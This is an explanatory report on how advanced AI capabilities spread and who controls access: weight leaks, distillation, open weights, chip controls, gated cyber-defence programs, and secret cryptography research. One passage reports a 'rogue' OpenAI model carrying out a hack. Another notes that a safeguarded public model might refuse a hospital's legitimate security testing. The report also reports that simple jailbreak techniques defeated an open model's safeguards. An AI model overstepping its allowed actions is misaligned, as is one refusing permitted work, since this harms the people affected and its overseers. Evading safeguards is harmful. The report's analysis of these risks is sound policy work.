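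The best-known leak involved Meta's LLaMA model, which many people outside the company already had. In February 2023 Meta began giving the model's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on an internet forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already copied them.

Companies can protect a model's weights by keeping them on a few closely guarded computers and limiting how fast data can leave. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, a model of that size would fit on a portable hard drive, but sending it out at one megabyte per second would take almost 13 days, which gives security staff time to notice. But a company that serves millions of customers has to run its model in many data centers, so it has many copies to protect.

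An employee may be able to steal AI secrets without breaking in. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) recounts that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The files concerned Google's chips and data centers, not a finished model, but they could have helped a rival build one.

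The main defense against insiders is to make sure that nobody can copy a model's weights on their own. Companies can require a second person's approval and log every access. These measures slow down research, since many engineers work with the weights every day.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a stronger "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a "student" model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights.

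Even a small number of one model's answers can be useful for training another. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 Chinese and English examples to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This case is from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

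On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the accusations:

| Company | What the US agencies accuse it of |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Running organized campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024 |
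| Moonshot AI | Collecting millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT for its Kimi models from mid-2025 |
| Alibaba | Distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracting records of models' reasoning and other training data |
| StepFun | Copying reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | Extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

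The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government directed them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Beijing also rejected them the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). None of the six companies answered journalists' requests for comment.

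In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation to US officials as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. CyberScoop reports that the US agencies called it "the core" of the companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

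The documents Reuters found show that distillation is common, but not how much of China's progress it explains. Measuring that would require training the same leading model with and without answers from American models. The two accounts may also be closer than they sound, because distillation could be the largest single factor and still explain less than half of the progress.

Prominent US companies have also built products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But the Chinese developers published those models for others to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid much of what the agencies describe.

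The main defense is to detect and block accounts that collect answers in bulk. The agencies also suggested that companies secretly give suspected distillers slightly altered answers. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

Just Security argues that such technical measures will not deter Chinese developers and that the government should act. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and export blacklisting in July, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

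A gang or terrorist group is unlikely to distill a frontier model itself. But most of the six accused companies publish the weights of at least some of their models, so abilities that an American company sells with safeguards can end up in a file that anyone can download.

### Open-weight release

Developers cannot monitor the users of an open-weight model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests still helps a little, but users can often undo it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Developers' main defenses are therefore the steps they can take before release, such as testing the model, delaying publication or withholding the weights.

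Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. In August 2026 it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The published safeguards were still weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated these safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier Chinese open-weight models.

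### How far behind are downloadable models?

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the best closed models on a general index of AI ability, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

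The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single figure can mislead. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In October 2026, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

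AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests the gap has not changed much since. Claude Mythos 5 came out in June and Kimi's weights in November, about five months later.

These estimates compare models that companies have released. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Defenders with early access to a private model may therefore have more time than these estimates suggest.

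### What happens to the price?

Having a model is only useful to people who can afford to run it, but this barrier is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold per year. If a task costs $1,000 today and its price follows this trend, the cost after *t* years will be:

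$1,000 ÷ 13ᵗ

That is about $77 after one year and $6 after two.

The price of a new AI ability usually falls faster at first. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 75-fold per year initially and 4.7-fold per year two years later. At those rates, the price of a $1,000 task would fall over the next year to about $13 if AI had only just become able to do it, but to about $213 if AI had been able to do it for two years.

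Suppose only a closed model can do the task today, and an open-weight model catches up in six months. On the average trend, the task would then cost about $280. A year after that, anyone with the downloaded model could do it for about $21.

AISI's tests give this some support. On hacking tasks that both models solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, cost $15.17. This 2.5-fold difference is close to the 2.4-fold fall that the trend predicts over four months. But DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than a Claude model from five months earlier, so individual cases can differ greatly from the trend.

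Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 completed a real task at close to this price. It turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. The price of such attacks may not fall as fast as the price of answering test questions. An attacker also has to check the results and find victims.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialized chips or more. The United States has restricted sales of the best of these chips to China since 2022. It announced further limits in November 2026, according to AsiaOne.

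Some chips get past export controls. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case that involved exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough to run a model for many users but far fewer than the leading developers use for training.

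Chinese companies can also lawfully rent advanced American chips through cloud services, without bringing them into China. The main defenses are requiring chip sellers to check who the final buyer is and cloud companies to check their customers. Members of Congress have proposed bills to restrict this kind of remote access.

China has much less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's large data center in Horinger, which uses Chinese-designed chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Export controls probably explain part of this gap, but American companies also spend far more on chips.

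Chip controls do much less against a small group, which can download a model that someone else trained. The largest open-weight models need an expensive server, but people can rent one by the hour. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the performance of the best AI systems within a year.

### Is AI like nuclear material?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, 80 years after the first ones. One reason is that the material for a bomb is hard to make and comparatively easy to track. It might seem that governments could contain dangerous AI the same way, but the comparison works much better for chips than for weights:

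| | Nuclear material | Model weights | Large chip clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting more | Requires large, costly plants | Copying costs almost nothing | Requires chips from a few advanced factories |
| Noticing theft | Some of the material is missing | The owner still has the original | Some of the chips are missing |
| Finding it | Inspectors can measure it | Copies can be on any hard drive | Buildings and power use are visible |
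| Taking it back | Possible | Impossible once copies spread | Possible |

Copying a model's weights leaves no trace in the weights themselves. A company might notice a theft in its network records, but it could not tell how many more copies the thief had made. An international agreement modeled on nuclear inspections would therefore have to focus on chips.

Controlling chips is only partly comparable to controlling bomb material. Chips have millions of legitimate users, so strict controls would burden the public far more than limits on bomb material do. Guarding chips can limit how many copies of a model someone runs, or how quickly they train a new one, but a single copy may be enough for an attack.

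The biggest difference between AI and enriched uranium is that AI abilities spread even if nobody steals anything. Other developers learn to build similar models within months, and the price then falls. Controls on AI can therefore delay the spread of an ability, but they are unlikely to keep it scarce permanently.

### Is the time worth having?

Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of how defenders can use the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before GLM-5.3 gave everyone similar abilities about five months later.

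Anthropic has an interest in presenting its program as a success, and finding a weakness does not fix it. But an attacker who got GLM-5.3 in September would have found some of the easiest targets gone, so even a short delay can help if people use it to fix weaknesses.

The same delay helps less against biological attacks, because four to seven months would probably not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine. Governments could use the time for quicker measures, such as stocking protective equipment.

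### Do controls speed up rivals?

Critics argue that controls push rivals to develop the technology themselves. In 1946 the US Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear information, although British scientists had helped build the first atomic bomb. Britain then built its own and tested it in 1952.

Something similar may be happening with AI. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers with limited computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query many times. Beijing encourages the technique, and China is building data centers with its own chips. If American controls help create a strong Chinese chip industry, Washington will eventually lose its influence over Chinese AI.

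But China was trying to make its own advanced chips years before the 2022 controls, so it might have done much of this anyway. The small size of the Horinger data center also suggests that Chinese chips have not yet made up for the missing American ones. The gap in hacking ability has shrunk since 2025, so chip controls did not stop Chinese developers from catching up. This does not show that the controls helped them catch up, and the gap might be even smaller without the controls.

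This objection applies mainly to controls on countries that can build their own models and chips. A criminal who loses his account cannot respond by training a frontier model, and better protection for weights gives a rival no new reason to build its own models. Identity checks and weight security are therefore easier to justify than chip controls, though neither helps after someone publishes an equally capable model.

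## Who should have access to the most dangerous AI capabilities?

If developers can keep a new ability scarce for only a few months, who has it during that time matters a lot. In 2026 AI companies mostly decided who got access, although the US government sometimes overruled them.

### From open release to secrecy

Restricted release means offering a model, or one of its abilities, only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Companies used several versions of it in 2026, along with more open and more secretive arrangements:

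| Arrangement | Example | Who can use the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | GLM-5.3 | Anyone with suitable computers |
| General release with safeguards | Claude Fable 5.2 | Any customer, except where the safeguards step in |
| Identity checks | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | People and companies that prove who they are and say what they want it for |
| Approved groups | Anthropic's programs for cybersecurity and life sciences | Vetted security teams and researchers |
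| Early access for defenders | Project Glasswing | Organizations that Anthropic invited |
| Government-only version | The military version of Claude | Defense and intelligence agencies |
| Secret findings | Weaknesses that AI found in cryptography | A few company researchers and officials |

A company can sell one model under two of these arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to the safeguards. Most customers therefore lose little by using Fable, but people whose ordinary work resembles an attack, such as security testers and some biologists, may lose much more.

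This arrangement depends on how well the safeguards work. Anthropic sells another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to the public. With its safeguards off, Opus scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organizations could use. Someone who got around the safeguards on Opus might gain about as much hacking ability as an approved user of Mythos 5.1.

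### Anthropic's invited defenders

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, nobody could sign up for it. Anthropic's launch partners in Project Glasswing included the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, security firms such as CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, according to WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models. Companies critical to the internet and open-source maintainers had priority, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

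So access depended mainly on how many people relied on an organization's software. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, because one fix to Windows or Linux can protect millions of computers without their owners needing access to Mythos. It does less for organizations that rely on old or unusual software. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, but the launch partners included neither.

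Anthropic also had business ties to some of the companies it invited, including Amazon and Google, which are major investors in it. Both run a large part of the internet, so inviting them doesn't show favoritism, but no law required Anthropic to explain its choices to anyone it left out.

Unauthorized users reportedly got access to Mythos despite the restrictions, according to a headline in Feedbagel's *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*. Unauthorized access becomes harder to prevent as a developer approves more organizations. Anthropic later extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. If each let 20 employees use the model, 3,000 more people would have access. If criminals stole or bought one in 1,000 of those employees' logins, they would have three logins to the model.

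The US government caused a bigger disruption. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in June, then announced that the model was unavailable and apologized to customers. It later said that export controls on the model had been lifted and that it had restored access for "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. Mythos 5.1 was still limited to US organizations in September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

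Anthropic has since moved from invitations toward applications. Security teams can apply through its Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a similar program for the life sciences. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse. This makes approved users easier to monitor, but an American company may then hold a record of a customer's unfixed security flaws. Anthropic plans to offer an alternative in which the data stays on the customer's systems and software monitors it there.

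### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI started with broader access. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to give more proof that they were defenders. Individuals can verify themselves and companies can request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The application form for organizations asks who they are, what their relationship to OpenAI is and how they intend to use the program, and their answers become part of the contract.

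According to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*, OpenAI reasons that a model's risk depends on who uses it and how, as well as on what it can do. A request to find a way into a server may come from its owner or from a thief, and the model cannot distinguish them from the wording alone.

This approach is fairer to freelance researchers and small companies, which would never have been invited to Glasswing. But a passport doesn't show what its holder intends to do, so a criminal with no record could pass, as could a dishonest employee of a real security firm. OpenAI could end the contract over a false answer on the form, but that would matter little to a gang that already had what it wanted.

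OpenAI has tightened access as its models have improved. In September it said it would release GPT-6 Astra broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Checking customers does not stop a model from misbehaving when its developer is using it. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a hack by a "rogue" OpenAI model led members of Congress to propose letting the government shut down or restrict risky models.

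Both companies also have mixed incentives as gatekeepers. Axios notes that they are preparing to sell shares to the public, so they need to convince investors that business is good and governments that their models are safe. Approving more customers brings in money, while calling a model too dangerous to release can be good publicity.

### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026 the argument moved from who may use a model to whether the companies themselves should do certain research with it.

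Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps payments, passwords and private messages secret. A company can often fix a software flaw within days, but if the mathematics behind an encryption method turns out to be weak, banks, browsers and phones all have to switch to another method, which can take years. Many organizations were already replacing older methods with "post-quantum" ones, designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers.

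AI companies have published some of their work on this. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for signing digital messages, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. On November 30 Anthropic published further results on post-quantum methods.

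The dispute concerns separate findings that remain secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The companies had been talking to the NSA about this since the summer.

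On December 2 the government went public with two statements that were hard to reconcile. In one, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to the encryption that guards sensitive data. In the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

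A day later the New York Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reports a request for a pause but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The NSA has since pushed back on these reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

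In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They did not mention a pause and defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs".

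### Should the research slow down?

US intelligence officials reportedly fear that China could steal the work. The worry is reasonable because a mathematical idea may fit on a few pages and is much easier to smuggle out than a model with a trillion parameters. This risk would not arise if no one made the discovery.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous discovery, but she argues against slowing discovery itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust an encryption method because experts have spent years trying to break it and failed. If the experts stop trying, the method becomes no safer and its users know less about it. She also argues that no country or small group of companies can contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser has a commercial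 interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

An invented example shows when a pause would backfire. Suppose it takes 24 months to replace an encryption method, and a rival country will find the weakness in 12 months. If American researchers find it today and warn everyone, the rival can exploit it for 12 months before the replacement is finished. If a pause delays the discovery and warning by six months, the rival has 18 months. The pause helps only if it also delays the rival, which it would if the rival relied on theft.

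The example assumes that the discovery produces a new warning, but the government has already issued one for older encryption methods. A better way to break those methods would be worth stealing, yet it wouldn't change what most organizations need to do, except perhaps make them switch sooner. Research on the post-quantum replacements has a much clearer benefit, because the world is about to depend on them and could still change them. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought AI had become good at breaking codes at an almost ideal time, since the world was already choosing new ones (July remarks, quoted in Willison, 2026). The best policy may therefore be to limit attacks on the methods that organizations are abandoning and encourage attacks on the new ones.

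Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) describes how neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and people online were soon speculating that much of the internet was days or weeks from disaster. A bank that knew which method was weak could replace that one first.

Outsiders also cannot check a secret result. Green explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that some attacks are easy to verify because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret key. Human experts often have to check attacks that only make code-breaking somewhat faster, even when a computer has checked the proof, because the theorem may not mean quite what its authors think it means.

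The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American communications but breaks foreign ones, so it benefits from weaknesses that others have not yet fixed. In this case it urged people to switch to safer methods, which is evidence against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weakness for itself. Someone without that conflict should still check its decisions.

### What would change if Congress acted?

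The companies mostly decide who gets access, but the government has more influence than it admits. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime".

A government may have good reasons to stop a release without explaining the danger in public. But if it keeps the rules secret too, nobody can tell whether it stopped a model because the model was dangerous or because the developer had annoyed the president. This is a realistic concern because a judge found in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it.

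On December 3 Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
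|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government safety standards, including for models used only inside a company | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. That could still be an improvement, because a company can challenge a decision more easily when a law sets out the procedure.

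Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it let technology companies regulate themselves on social media. Critics of licensing can reply that large companies often adapt to regulators, while small ones cannot afford the paperwork. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act tried to avoid this problem by covering only developers that spend heavily on AI research, according to Rep. Obernolte's office.

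Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the government could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Downloadable models have recently been four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, so by the time most of the act applies, anyone might have the abilities that worry Congress today.

These bills are also mainly about whether a company may release a model. If a regulator approved a model for vetted users only, the company would probably still choose the users.

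### Who is shut out, and who watches the gatekeeper?

Supporters of early access for defenders argue that a head start is most useful before attackers have the same tools. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. People outside the program have to wait for access, but they can still benefit when participants fix shared software. Oversight is the weak point because the developer picks the defenders and also judges whether the program is working. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and those auditors could be asked to check who was refused access and why.

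Others worry more about concentrated power. If only two companies and an intelligence agency can find flaws in everyone's software, they could spy on rivals, favor their friends or make a mistake that nobody else can notice. The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the "private holding" of these organizations. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) also opposes "a permanent monopoly over discovery".

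Wider access would let more people check them, but some of those people would be attackers. If 100,000 people passed an identity check and one in 1,000 was dishonest, 100 attackers would get a powerful tool. Whether this is acceptable depends on what each attacker could do with it. If the tool finds ordinary software flaws, the other 99,900 users might fix more flaws than the attackers could exploit. If it substantially helps people make a contagious virus, even one attacker would be too many. Arguments about access that treat cyber and biological capabilities alike are therefore likely to be wrong about one of them.

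Supporters of open weights want no gatekeeper. Their best argument is that a university or a small country that has downloaded a model can study it, adapt it and keep using it whatever Washington or the developer decides, and can keep its data on its own computers. But nobody can monitor the users or withdraw the model, and users still depend on some company choosing to publish the next one. Openness is easiest to defend for models that add little to what people can already download.

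A licensing system would at least have a gatekeeper whom voters could remove and courts could overrule. But American voters and courts would have little reason to consider users in countries like Kenya or Peru, who would be bound by the gatekeeper's decisions without having a say in them.

International control could give them one. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies backed a step in this direction in July, when they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. Their statement was about the speed of progress, not who gets access, but the same body could handle both.

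The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a possible model. Its members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and in return have a claim to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement might similarly promise every member's defenders early access if the member kept the models secure and punished misuse. It would face obstacles also seen in the talks on autonomous weapons. The countries with the technology would have to give up some control over it, and any one of them could block decisions in a body that worked by consensus. If the body worked by majority vote, the United States might not join.

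### Countries that depend on foreign suppliers

The withdrawal of Mythos 5 showed how little foreign customers can rely on access. Anthropic had invited organizations from more than fifteen countries to use the earlier Mythos Preview, but it restored Mythos 5 only to American organizations. A decision in Washington could end an ally's access even if the ally was in good standing with the developer.

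Some allies can offer expertise in exchange for access. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests OpenAI's models with the safeguards off because the company finds its expertise useful. Poorer countries rarely have such an institute, and many also have old computers and few security staff, so they may need help most.

There are good reasons to be cautious about giving foreign governments access. Some would use a model that finds software flaws to break into journalists' phones, and others could not stop a rival's spies from stealing their login. But shutting out foreigners can harm the country that does it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so American companies made deliberately weak versions for foreign customers. Much software still supported those versions after the rules changed, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many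 websites, including American ones, to use them.

### A hospital asks for help

Suppose a public hospital has a three-person security team and is in a country without its own frontier AI developer. A local company wrote its patient-records system, and some of the hospital's scanners are fifteen years old. The team wants a model that can find security flaws in these systems before a criminal gang does.

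Money is probably not the main obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Checking the records system would cost $1,200 if it took 100 million tokens of reading and 10 million of writing.

Under the rules of April 2026, the hospital would not have been invited. Its Windows computers and web browsers would have become safer as Microsoft and Google fixed their products, but nobody in Glasswing would have looked at the local records system. Under the September rules for Mythos 5.1, the hospital would have been refused because of its address, even if it had fully proved its identity.

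OpenAI's program looks more promising, since the team could apply without an invitation. The team would probably get some extra access if OpenAI could verify its documents, though perhaps not to the strongest abilities. Anthropic's newer application route might also work if it accepted foreign hospitals. In the meantime, the team could use a public model such as Fable, but the model might refuse to run the tests the team needed.

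Because GLM-5.3 has open weights, the team could download it today, run it on a rented server and keep the hospital's flaws private. The gang could do the same, and it would need only one flaw it could exploit, while the hospital would have to find the important ones and persuade the local company to fix them.

American licensing would delay access to the model for both the hospital and the gang. The delay would help the hospital only if someone repaired its software in the meantime. An international scheme might give the country's national cyber agency access, which would let it test every hospital in the country for vulnerabilities. That would be a good outcome in a well-governed country, but the agency would have to let outsiders inspect its logs to show that it wasn't also looking for vulnerabilities in the opposition party's computers.

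None of these rules addresses whether the hospital needs the model at all. It needs a list of the flaws in its systems and help fixing them. A company or an international team could run the model for the hospital, after checking that the hospital controlled the system, so nobody at the hospital would have to hold a powerful hacking tool. Anthropic already has a security product, Claude Security, that runs on Mythos 5.2. A service like this could reach far more small organizations than a list of approved users, at less risk.

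It would still have to handle the results carefully. If forty other hospitals used the same records system, the list of flaws would also be a guide to attacking them, so the testers should tell the system's maker first and give it time to prepare a fix. But if the manufacturer of the old scanners no longer issues updates, the hospital would have to disconnect them from its network or buy new ones, even if it had a perfect list of their flaws.
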